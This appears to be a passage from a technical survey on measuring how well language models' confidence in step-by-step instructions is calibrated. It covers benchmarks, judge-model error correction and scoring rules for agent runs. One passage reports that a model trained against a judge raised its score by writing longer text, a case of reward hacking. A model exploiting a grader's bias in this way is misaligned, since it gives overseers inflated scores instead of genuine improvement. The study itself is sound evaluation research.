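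Some tests on biology protocols use planted errors, whose locations are known. But these errors may not resemble the faults that models produce on their own. Most of the faults that Chang and colleagues found in model-written procedures were omissions, missing or wrong quantities, unsafe actions and contradictions between steps. The researcher also chooses what share of the test cases are faulty, so confidence calibrated on the test may not be calibrated on real requests.

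Automated tests can check instructions by running the installed software or simulating the steps, which gives a result instead of an opinion about the text. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs a model's actions in a simulated household and sorts the failures into missing, extra and misordered steps. Such tests catch only the faults they check for. The faulty TensorFlow guide, for example, would pass a test that loads the library but fail one that looks for the graphics card.

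Having people follow the steps comes closest to testing what a user wants to know, but a failure may be due to the follower's mistake rather than a fault in the text. Such trials are also rare. The how-to site wikiHow marks articles whose steps its staff have physically carried out, and only 59 of the 2,920 articles that Rahmani and colleagues used have that mark. Some procedures are also hard to judge by trying them. Chang and colleagues' collection includes a daily routine for preventing leg ulcers, which a person could follow for months without learning whether it had helped.

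### Critical failures

Chang and colleagues combined reference texts with written criteria to label procedures on a large scale. GPT-4.1 extracted goals and ordered steps from 980,000 web pages, with one action per step. They kept procedures of 5 to 15 steps, and GPT-4.1 removed those that depended on a particular product or organization, required clicking through an interface, or had no fixed order. It then rewrote each goal to state its constraints and listed the materials used in the steps. The result was 351,162 procedures. The test set, How2Bench, has 500 procedures on each of 14 topics. The filters would have excluded the TensorFlow guide, because they remove tasks that depend on a software product or a terminal.

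The model under test gets the goal, the materials and the number of steps, and writes that many one-sentence steps. A judge model then compares them with the reference procedure and lists every critical failure, meaning an omission, wrong action, contradiction or vagueness serious enough to prevent the goal from being reached or make the instructions unusable. Harmless differences, such as a different message on a gift, don't count. A procedure with any critical failure fails, and How2Score is the share of procedures that pass.

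Chang and colleagues first used GPT-5 as the judge, then built How2Judge, a cheaper judge that other researchers could run themselves. They collected about 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts on procedures from 14 models, running GPT-5 twice on each procedure and keeping only the cases where both verdicts matched. They then trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to reproduce those verdicts.

How2Judge can be inconsistent. One goal involved copying a plasmid, a ring of DNA, in a machine that heats and cools the sample. Claude Opus 4.5's procedure called for "appropriate cycling conditions", and How2Judge passed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's procedure called for a program "optimized for" the task, and How2Judge failed it for omitting the temperatures and times, which Claude had also omitted. GPT-5 refused to give the steps, and How2Score counts a refusal as a critical failure. A refusal contains no claim to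 be correct, so a calibration test should count it separately.

Chang and colleagues checked the judges against three people, who each labeled the same 200 procedures. They left out procedures that needed specialist knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about laboratory protocols. Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the pilots it was only 0.273. Many annotators treated every departure from the reference as critical, or overlooked plain errors in fluent text. The researchers then improved the training, gave candidates a qualifying test and chose the three who did best. Those three reached an alpha of 0.593 on whether a procedure fails.

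By majority vote, the three annotators judged about half of the 200 procedures faulty. With that split, an alpha of 0.593 means that two annotators agreed roughly 80% of the time and one of the three disagreed with the others on about 60 procedures. GPT-5 matched the majority on 83.0% of the procedures, and How2Judge matched it on 80.5%. Individual annotators matched the other two 84.7% to 88.5% of the time.

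When the annotators had to agree on where a procedure first fails, alpha fell to 0.307. The examples suggest several reasons. In one procedure, an early step cuts a board into five equal pieces, and a later step puts the largest piece on top. The steps clearly contradict each other, but either could be wrong. In the apartment sale that skips the 30-day wait, the missing step isn't there to mark, so one annotator might mark the step before the gap and another the step after it. Two annotators who notice different faults will also agree that the procedure fails but disagree about where.

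Confidence in a whole procedure is therefore easier to check than confidence in a single step. Hazards are especially hard to estimate from such labels.

The number of steps was the main predictor of whether a procedure failed. Chang and colleagues estimated the effect for seven models, controlling for topic, the number of materials and the length of the text relative to the reference. Each additional step multiplied the odds of having no critical failure by 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the model. The effect was smallest for GPT-5, at 0.846. On average, 68% of GPT-5's procedures had no critical failure, and starting from that probability, five more steps lower it to about 48%. Procedures with more steps may be harder tasks, but they also give the judge more chances to flag something. Wordier text had the opposite effect, and for GPT-5, an increase of about 12 percentage points in length relative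 to the reference offset one extra step.

### Valid plans in the wrong order

StepBench, the benchmark by Rahmani and colleagues, turns 6,885 wikiHow procedures into five tasks. A model has to choose the last step from four options, choose a missing step from four options, find a step swapped in from another procedure, put shuffled steps in order, and write the next step. The first four have fixed answers. A judge checks the fifth, as well as full procedures written from the goal alone, for critical failures. The valid-plan rate is the share of full procedures without a critical failure. The table gives percentages for six of the 14 configurations tested.

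| Model | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Order | Next step | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A Reasoning | 67.9 | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 70.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 65.4 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
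| Qwen3 4B | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 64.1 | 11.2 |

GPT-5.6-sol had the best ordering accuracy, 63.0%, but it restored the reference order for only 33.1% of procedures with nine or more steps. It wrote valid plans 92.1% of the time. On 214 procedures published in 2026, its valid-plan rate was 15.7 points lower after adjusting for topic and length. Memorization of the older articles could explain this drop, but so could the shorter goals in the 2026 set.

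The gap between ordering and writing exists partly because the ordering score requires an exact match, so two swapped steps count as a complete failure. On a measure that gives credit for close answers, GPT-5.6-sol scored 76.6 out of 100 on the longest procedures. Output format also contributes to the gap, since the scoring program could not read 440 of Gemini 3 Flash's ordering answers, about 6% of the total, and counted each as wrong.

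Several orders may also be valid. If a nine-step procedure has three separate pairs of steps that a person could do in either order, it has eight valid orders. A model that picks one of them at random never makes a mistake but matches the reference only 12.5% of the time. In How2Bench's reference procedure for stamping pictures in a Bible, inking the stamp comes before putting a mat under the page. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all put the mat step first, and How2Judge found no critical failure in any of the three.

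Writing may also be an easier task, because a model can choose steps whose order it knows and leave out or combine the others. In the ordering task, it must order every listed step, and those steps average only seven words. Rahmani and colleagues did not count the valid orders for each procedure, so we don't know how many of GPT-5.6-sol's ordering errors would have caused someone following the steps to fail. If the model were 80% confident in its orders and 80% of them would work, exact matching would still make it look overconfident by 17 points.

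Across the 14 configurations, ordering accuracy and the valid-plan rate have a rank correlation of 0.96. Ordering accuracy is therefore an easy way to compare models, but the correlation doesn't show which of a model's plans will fail.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

How2Judge agrees with the human majority on 81.4% of sound procedures and 79.6% of faulty ones. Suppose the human majority is always right and a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 procedures, of which 900 are sound. The model is perfectly calibrated, but How2Judge would pass about 733 of the sound procedures and 20 of the faulty ones, or 75% of the total, so the model would appear overconfident by 15 points.

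In general, let s be the share of sound procedures that the judge passes, f the share of faulty ones that it fails, and θ the true share of sound procedures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected pass rate a and solve for θ, a correction that dates from 1978:

$$a=s\,\theta+(1-f)(1-\theta),\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{a+f-1}{s+f-1}$$

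With How2Judge's rates, the denominator is 0.61. The pass rate of 75.3% then gives (0.753 + 0.796 − 1)/0.61, or 90%.

| Truly sound | How2Judge passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 90% | 75% |

A calibrated model therefore looks overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low. A model that assigns 75% confidence to procedures that are sound 90% of the time would look perfectly calibrated.

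*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) corrects the ECE by applying the same idea in each confidence bin. It replaces each verdict with a corrected label, f/(s + f − 1) for a pass and −(1 − f)/(s + f − 1) for a fail. For How2Judge these are about 1.30 and −0.33. Neither value makes sense as a label for one procedure, but the average of the corrected labels in a bin estimates the true share of sound procedures. The same labels correct the Brier score, because for outcomes of 0 or 1 the squared error (p − y)² equals p² + (1 − 2p)y, and the corrected label can replace y in that expression. In the example, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09.

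The judge's errors also pull AUROC toward 0.5 if they don't depend on confidence. When 90% of procedures are sound, about 97% of those that How2Judge passes are sound, but so are 68% of those that it fails. The errors multiply AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the difference between these shares, about 0.30, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.59.

On average, errors of this kind don't change the ranking of confidence measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that errors correlated with confidence do distort the ranking. In the question-answering tests by Ilia and Aziz, the best of seven confidence measures often ranked fourth to sixth when the judge was poor.

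Such a correlation is plausible for procedures, because Chang and colleagues found that wordier versions of the same procedure can get higher scores. When they trained Qwen3-8B to do well on How2Score using a reward that kept its text near the reference length, its score rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Without that reward, the score rose to 67.0% and the text was 53% longer than the references. If a model is also more confident in its longer answers, the judge's errors will make that confidence look more informative than it is.

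The correction also assumes that s and f are the same for every model, but the published scores are inconsistent with that. With its stated error rates, How2Judge would pass 20% of procedures even if all of them were faulty, yet it passed only 6% of those from OLMo 2 1B, a very small model. The StepBench judge passes 84.8% of sound plans and fails 80.2% of faulty ones, so GPT-5.6-sol's valid-plan rate of 92.1% corrects to an impossible 111%. Sampling error in the 84.8% is unlikely to explain this. The judge probably passes more of the sound plans from a strong model than from the models in the human study, and it may pass more of the faulty ones too.

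Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such differences on exam questions. For biology answers judged by Mistral Large, s + f − 1 was 0.38 when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the answers but only 0.09 when Gemma 3 12B did. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look clearly worse. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model separately before using shared rates.

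Even with the right assumptions, the correction is imprecise because the error rates come from only 200 procedures. Under the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, the corrected 90% has a margin of about 18 points either way with 100 procedures in the bin, and would still have a margin of about 11 points if How2Judge scored an unlimited number. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the judge comes from s, so at high confidence, extra human labels are more useful on sound procedures than on faulty ones.

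Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate the error rates without true labels, using the pattern of agreement among several judges. This requires the judges' errors to be independent given the true label. GPT-5 and How2Judge do not meet this requirement. They agree on 90.5% of the human-labeled procedures, compared with the roughly 70% expected if their errors were independent. Higher agreement is expected when one judge learned from the other.

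### Step size and valid alternatives

The error rate depends on how the same text is divided into steps. If one of ten actions is wrong, 10% of the steps are wrong when each step has one action, and 20% are wrong when each has two. A confidence of 90% per step is right in the first case and too high in the second. Chang and colleagues ask for one main action per step, but the reference for the plasmid procedure puts seven temperature settings into a single step, so one wrong temperature counts the same as seven.

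The judge's error rates also apply only to the step size at which they were measured. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of sound steps, independently of each other, rejects about 19% of sound nine-step procedures. Using the rate for whole procedures to correct step labels would therefore give badly wrong results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle transactions, likewise warns against mixing error rates for single turns with those for broader patterns of failure. It adds that when a judge reports no failures, no correction can recover the true failure rate, and only independent human labels can help.

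Labels also depend on how strictly the judge treats alternatives. For the same procedures from Qwen3-8B, Chang and colleagues got a How2Score of 38.5% with How2Judge, 32.6% with GPT-5 and 20.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison of models from three companies, the ranking was the same with every judge. Consistent rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard but not for calibration, which depends on the absolute scores. A model with these scores and an average confidence of 38% would appear well calibrated overall under How2Judge's labels but overconfident by about 18 points under Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

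The instructions in both benchmarks tell the judge to accept harmless differences, but the judge still relies on the reference. In one StepBench example, the reference recipe for red lentil dhal calls for soaking the lentils for eight hours, and a candidate that soaks them for 30 minutes counts as a critical failure, although many cooks don't soak red lentils at all. The StepBench instructions also describe the reference as guaranteed to work and tell the judge to use as little outside knowledge as possible. But when people checked 200 of the StepBench references, they judged only 81.5% to be correct, meaning complete, free of unnecessary steps and in a logical order.

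Chang and colleagues reduce the number of valid alternatives by giving the model the list of materials and the number of steps. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also gives the model hints that a user's request would lack. For ordering, a fairer label would record only which steps must come before which others, so that an order would count as wrong only if it broke a real dependency. Rahmani and colleagues describe CaT-Bench, a test on recipes that includes questions about these dependencies between pairs of steps.

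## Scoring confidence over a whole procedure

Once the labels are settled, a tester has to choose which forecast to score. A model can forecast whether each step will succeed. Before the follower starts, it can also forecast whether the whole procedure will succeed, then update that forecast as the follower works through the steps.

### Three kinds of forecast

Suppose a test has N attempts, each by one follower. In attempt j, $c_{jt}$ is the model's confidence in step t, and $y_{jt}$ is 1 if that step succeeds. $F_{j0}$ is the forecast for the whole procedure before the start, $F_{jt}$ is the updated forecast after step t, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the follower reaches the goal. With S steps and C updated forecasts in total, the three Brier scores are:

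$$B_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j,t}(c_{jt}-y_{jt})^2\qquad B_{\text{start}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(F_{j0}-Y_j)^2\qquad B_{\text{updated}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j,t}(F_{jt}-Y_j)^2$$

Suppose a model gives each step of a three-step guide a 90% chance of success and the whole guide a 73% chance. It raises its forecast for the whole guide to 81% after step 1 succeeds and to 90% after step 2 succeeds, but step 3 fails. The step forecasts score 0.28, the forecast before the start scores 0.53, and the updated forecasts score 0.73. The updated forecasts score worst, although it was reasonable to raise them after each success. Testers should therefore compare models only on the same kind of forecast.

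A written guide normally has only a forecast for each step and one made before the start, unless someone following it reports back. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the correct updated forecast $q_t$ as the chance of final success given everything that has happened up to step $t$. To measure $q_t$ directly, a tester would restart many attempts from the same point and count how many succeed.

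### How pooling hides late overconfidence

For updated forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose Trajectory-Checkpoint ECE, or TC-ECE. A checkpoint is a point in a run at which the model gives a forecast. TC-ECE pairs each forecast with the final result of its run, pools the pairs from all checkpoints, and sorts them into M bins by forecast:

$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{C}\,\bigl|\bar Y_m-\bar F_m\bigr|$$

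Here $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin m, $\bar F_m$ is their average, and $\bar Y_m$ is the share that belong to successful runs.

Pooling forecasts across checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and forecasts a 70% chance of success at an early checkpoint and again at a late one. Eighty runs succeed before the late checkpoint, and only 2 of the 20 that reach it succeed. The early forecast is 12 points too low because 82% of all runs succeed, and the late forecast is 60 points too high because only 10% of the runs that reach that checkpoint do. But 84 of the 120 pooled forecasts (70%) belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero.

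Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, calculate the error separately at each turn of a conversation and call the result ECE@T:

$$\text{ECE@}T=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{Tm}}{N_T}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_{Tm}-\mathrm{conf}_{Tm}\bigr|$$

ECE@T uses only the $N_T$ answers given at turn T, of which $n_{Tm}$ fall in bin m. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions and then received messages meant to make it change its answers. When confidence was the probability of the answer's text, ECE was 0.06 at the first turn, 0.26 at the second and 0.09 over all turns pooled. Each turn has its own answer and label, so ECE@T resembles a score for step forecasts here. For updated forecasts, a tester can use the same formula with the final result as the label.

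Lin and colleagues found that an agent was overconfident late in its runs. The agent, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles. It could take up to six steps, and at each one it forecast whether its final answer would be correct. The last column of the table shows the gap after a standard correction, which adjusts each forecast based on how often such forecasts came true in other runs.

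| Step | Runs | Average forecast | Runs that succeeded | Gap (points) | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The forecasts were only about 1 point too high on average across all 954 checkpoints. The correction cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the last two gaps grew.

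ECE tends to be too high in small groups, so reporting the worst ECE at any step does not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model with as many runs at each step as the real forecasts had. Its worst ECE was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, and the ratio for the real forecasts before correction was 2.3. The signed gap in the table is more useful because it needs fewer runs and shows the direction of the error.

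### A baseline that uses only the step number

The same study tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the HotpotQA questions and collected forecasts in the 50-step ALFWorld runs of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Near the end of their runs, all four models were overconfident: Qwen2.5-32B by 29 points, Qwen3.5-9B by 42, Gemini by 61 and Llama by 83. Gemini's figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Early in the runs, Gemini and Llama were already overconfident, while the two Qwen models were underconfident.

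Lin and colleagues then compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number. It estimates from other runs how often a run still going at step t succeeds. The table leaves out Gemini.

| Agent | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
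| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was better on every measure. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below guessing, so its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which did no better than guessing, but they were much worse calibrated.

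The baseline has an advantage because it learned from labeled runs. When the researchers corrected the stated forecasts, also using labeled runs, Llama's TC-ECE fell below 0.001. The correction removed the misleading ranking but didn't produce a useful one. The corrected forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498 and a Brier score of 0.098, the same as a constant forecast of 11%.

In ALFWorld, the step number helps predict success because successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit. With a written guide, the pattern reverses because nobody succeeds before the last step and people stop when something goes wrong. In the earlier example of 20 steps that each work 97% of the time, without repairs, the chance of success rises from 54% at the start to 74% after ten successful steps. A model whose forecast rises by the same amount adds no information beyond the step number. The test therefore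 also needs a step-number baseline for written guides, fitted to the results of people who follow them.

### Length as a confounder

A confidence measure can appear to detect faults when it only tracks length. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 short guides, of which 80 work, and 40% to each of 100 long guides, of which 40 work. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.71. Within each group, however, the AUROC is 0.5, so the forecasts don't help a reader choose between two guides of the same length.

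*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports this problem in recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.681 in ALFWorld, 0.722 in the text game TextWorld and 0.850 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. The trained agent's confidence still held some information beyond those two variables, because with their effect removed its AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

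The paper also separates the possible sources of a high AUROC by restricting which forecasts it compares. Comparing average confidence between tasks measures whether the agent recognizes hard tasks. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of the step number. The equivalent test for written instructions is to have the model write several guides for the same goal and check whether it is more confident in the ones that work.

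A baseline may use only information available when the model makes its forecast. That includes the number of steps in a written guide, but not the final length of an agent's run, which is known only once the run ends and can reveal the result. In the HotpotQA test, 77% of runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but nobody could use that baseline while a run was in progress.

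Long runs also contribute more checkpoints. Llama succeeded in 32% of its ALFWorld runs, but only 11% of its checkpoints belong to successful runs, because the failures lasted longer. A low TC-ECE therefore requires forecasts that average close to 11%, which would be far too low for a new run. Lin and colleagues recommend also reporting a version that gives each run the same total weight.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

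Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score, or TPS, which compares every forecast in a run of T steps with the final result:

$$\mathrm{TPS}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,S(F_t,Y)$$

S is a strictly proper score, where higher is better. Raghu and colleagues mainly use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual result. A 90% forecast of success scores −0.11 if the run succeeds and −2.30 if it fails. The weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. The standard weights, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in a three-step run, favor early forecasts because they leave more time to act.

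Because S is strictly proper and every weight is positive, the expected total is highest only when the forecast at every step equals $q_t$. For a written guide with a single forecast made before the start, TPS is the log or Brier score, with the sign reversed where needed.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the forecasts in a run to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest, before calculating ECE or a Brier score. Raghu and colleagues show that averaging can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at step 1 and becomes either 70% or 30% at step 2. Correct forecasts average 60% or 40%. A model that exaggerates its second forecast to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, which matches the true chance at step 2, so its expected Brier score is better by 0.01.

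In a test of the metrics, Gemma 4 31B acted as an agent in Tau2-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 44% of the 201 runs with a result, but its stated confidence was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. A standard correction lowered these to 33%, 34% and 47%.

| Forecasts | AUROC | ECE per run | TPS, log | TPS, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.623 | 0.537 | −6.35 | −0.543 |
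| Corrected | 0.611 | 0.082 | −0.68 | −0.243 |
| 44% every time | 0.500 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.247 |

The correction changed AUROC by about 0.3 standard errors and the log version of TPS by about 43 standard errors. The order of the forecasts hardly changed, so AUROC did not reveal that the model had stated 95% where it should have stated 34%. Anyone who uses the forecast to decide whether to call in a person needs to know about that overconfidence. ECE also changed, but the constant forecast still has the best ECE. The corrected forecasts barely beat the constant one on TPS.

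The large change in the log score should be treated with some caution, because a lower cap on the forecasts would have made it much smaller. A tester has to cap the forecasts because a forecast of 100% for a run that fails would score minus infinity. Raghu and colleagues use a cap of 99.9999% in the correction, so such a forecast scores −13.8. The Brier version needs no cap and ranks the three sets of forecasts in the same order.

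The weights can also give the best score to a miscalibrated forecast. The proof requires weights fixed in advance, but Raghu and colleagues calculate them from the actual length of each run, which may depend on whether the run succeeds. Suppose half the runs succeed after three steps and the other half fail after 30. The forecast at step 1 gets a weight of 1/2 in successful runs and 2/31 in failed ones. The best-scoring forecast at step 1 is then 89%, although the true chance of success is 50%. Calculating the weights from the step limit, without rescaling them for runs that end early, avoids this.

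### Unfinished attempts

Leaving out attempts without a result can make a model look well calibrated when it isn't. Suppose a model gives a guide an 80% chance of working. Of 100 people who try it, 40 give up and 60 finish, 48 of them successfully. The success rate is 80% among those who finished, which matches the forecast, but 48% among everyone who started.

Raghu and colleagues had 500 WebShop runs, each limited to 30 steps. Of these, 163 produced a result, 145 reached the limit, and 192 stopped because the software couldn't read the agent's output. The researchers excluded those 192, since such a stop may itself be a sign of failure, which left 308 runs. Scoring only the 163 finished runs would drop the 145 that reached the limit, or 47% of that sample. Those 145 runs were about three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent's average confidence was nearly the same in both groups.

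When the researchers counted the 145 runs as failures, the average TPS rose from −0.82 to −0.66, even though the forecasts had not improved. The score rose because most forecasts were below 50%, and low forecasts score well on runs counted as failures. The same change lowered the score by 2.07 for one confidence measure that was usually high.

Not every stopped run would have failed. On HotpotQA, the researchers took 87 runs that had reached the step limit and let the agent continue each one up to ten times. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. About two thirds of the runs never succeeded, and 23% succeeded more than half the time. If q is the chance that a stopped run would have succeeded, its forecasts should get the expected score:

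$$q\,S(F_t,1)+(1-q)\,S(F_t,0)$$

This method assumes that stopping gives no further information about the result. This can be true of a fixed step limit, but people usually give up on a guide because it is going badly. For written instructions, it is simpler to include a time limit in the goal. If the forecast is for "the software works within two hours", everyone who gives up or runs out of time has failed, so no result is missing.

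### How many attempts a test needs

Estimates for later steps are less precise because fewer runs reach those steps without an error. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, about 218 of 1,000 runs get through step 50 without an error. With 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate at the first step has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. With the remaining 218, the margin is 2.3 points, almost as large as the 3% failure rate.

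Adding checkpoints doesn't make up for a lack of runs. A test with 400 runs and 20 forecasts in each has 8,000 forecasts but only 400 final results. If the forecasts hardly change during a run, treating all 8,000 as independent makes the intervals about 4.5 times too narrow. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate intervals by resampling whole runs. They also refit every baseline and correction on each resample, which roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted forecasts in the HotpotQA test.

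Measuring the rate of severe failures, such as a guide that erases the user's files, takes far more attempts. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is $(1-r)^n$. With n = 300 and r = 0.99%, this chance is 5%, so 300 attempts without a severe failure are still consistent with a rate of about 1%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a severe failure. If all the attempts use the same guide, they provide little evidence about the model's other guides.

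Greatly underestimating the chance of a rare failure worsens the log score much more than the Brier score. Suppose the true chance of a severe failure is 1% and the model's forecast is 0.01%. The expected Brier score is then only 1% worse than the best possible, while the expected log penalty is 65% worse. A tester who cares about severe failures should record them separately and use the log score for those forecasts.

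### A test for 20-step instructions

The following design tests a model's confidence in a set of 400 software installation guides, each with 20 steps and a different goal. A different person follows each guide on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset. Having a program run the commands would be cheaper, but it would measure only whether the text is correct.

Before the first attempt, the tester writes a check for each step and one for the goal. An attempt succeeds if it passes the goal check within two hours. The tester records the first step that fails and, separately, any lost data or damage to the system. A second person repeats the checks on a sample of the attempts to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

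The model gives a probability that each of the 20 steps will work, assuming all earlier steps have worked, and a probability that the whole guide will work. The product of the step probabilities should be close to the probability for the whole guide. After steps 5, 10 and 15, the follower reports what happened and the model updates its forecast. The follower doesn't see any forecasts or get further advice, because either could change the result.

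Three baselines show what the model's confidence adds:

1. the overall success rate
2. the success rate among attempts still in progress at each checkpoint
3. a regression on features known before the start, such as the guide's word count and number of commands

The tester fits the baselines and any correction to the model's forecasts on half of the guides, scores them on the other half, then swaps the halves. In the HotpotQA test, a correction fitted on 25 labeled runs improved calibration in about three quarters of resamples, and one fitted on 200 almost always did. The correction did not improve the ranking, however many labels were used.

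All the guides have 20 steps, so the number of steps can't explain differences in confidence, but word count still can. The tester sorts the guides by word count into three groups of about 133 and calculates AUROC within each. If the tester later adds guides with 5 or 10 steps, those form separate groups.

The main result, chosen in advance, is the difference in Brier score between the forecast made before the start and the third baseline. The tester also reports ECE with five bins of 80 guides, AUROC, and the signed gap at each checkpoint, along with the number of attempts still in progress. The tester scores the updated forecasts with a TPS that weights the three checkpoints equally and adds nothing for checkpoints after an attempt has ended. The tester scores the step forecasts with a Brier score over attempts with no earlier failure. To compute intervals, the tester resamples whole guides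 2,000 times and refits the baselines and the correction each time.

If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nobody repairs a failure, 400 guides give roughly these 95% margins:

| Quantity | Guides | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate of 54% | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| Success rate of 80% in one bin | 80 | ±8.8 points |
| AUROC of 0.70, all guides | 400 | ±0.05 |
| AUROC of 0.70, one length group | 133 | ±0.09 |
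| Failure rate of 3% at step 20 | 224 | ±2.2 points |
| Severe failures, none seen | 400 | rate below 0.75% |

The test could therefore detect overconfidence of 10 points across all the guides, but would often miss it in a single bin.

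## Where a confidence estimate comes from

The test described above needs a probability for each step and one for the whole guide. A tester can ask the model for these numbers, read the probabilities it assigned to its own words, compare several guides for the same goal, or train a separate scorer on past results.

### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model for its confidence takes only an extra line in the prompt and a few more words of output. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives an example prompt for math problems. After solving the problem, the model must identify specific steps that could be wrong, without changing its answer, and then give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. For the TensorFlow guide, the same prompt might lead a model to flag the version number as doubtful.

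A model's stated confidence is generated text like the rest of its reply. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes evidence that models partly imitate how people in the training data express confidence. It also cites an extensive study that found stated confidence too high in models such as GPT-4. Training can improve these estimates. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the probability the model assigns to each possible confidence statement, such as "70%" or "80%", and trains the model with a score that is best when it picks the statement closest to its true chance of being right. This requires labeled answers and access to the model's weights.

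Stated confidence can't reflect a fact that the model lacks. If the model has no information about the version limit in the TensorFlow guide, that limit can't lower its stated confidence in step 9.

### Confidence stated during the work

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open-weight models solve math problems and output two confidence estimates after every step. One was for that step, and the other, called on-track confidence, was for all steps so far being correct. The models received no feedback while writing each solution, so the test resembles writing a guide more closely than an agent's run does.

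The models made 15,200 attempts. Theron analyzed the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to locate the first error in each attempt. In a check against human labels, Claude found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions. The analysis covers 2,017 attempts with an error.

| Model | On-track confidence at the first error | AUROC, on-track confidence | AUROC, step number alone | AUROC, on-track confidence at the same step number |
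|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 0.508 | 0.692 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.526 | 0.739 | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.502 | 0.706 | 0.500 |

Part of the step number's advantage comes from the labels. Every step after the first error counts as off track, so off-track steps tend to come late. The last column removes this effect by comparing only steps with the same number, and on-track confidence is still close to guessing. On-track confidence fell by 10 points or more at the first error in 8.7% of Llama's faulty attempts and in under 2% of the other models'.

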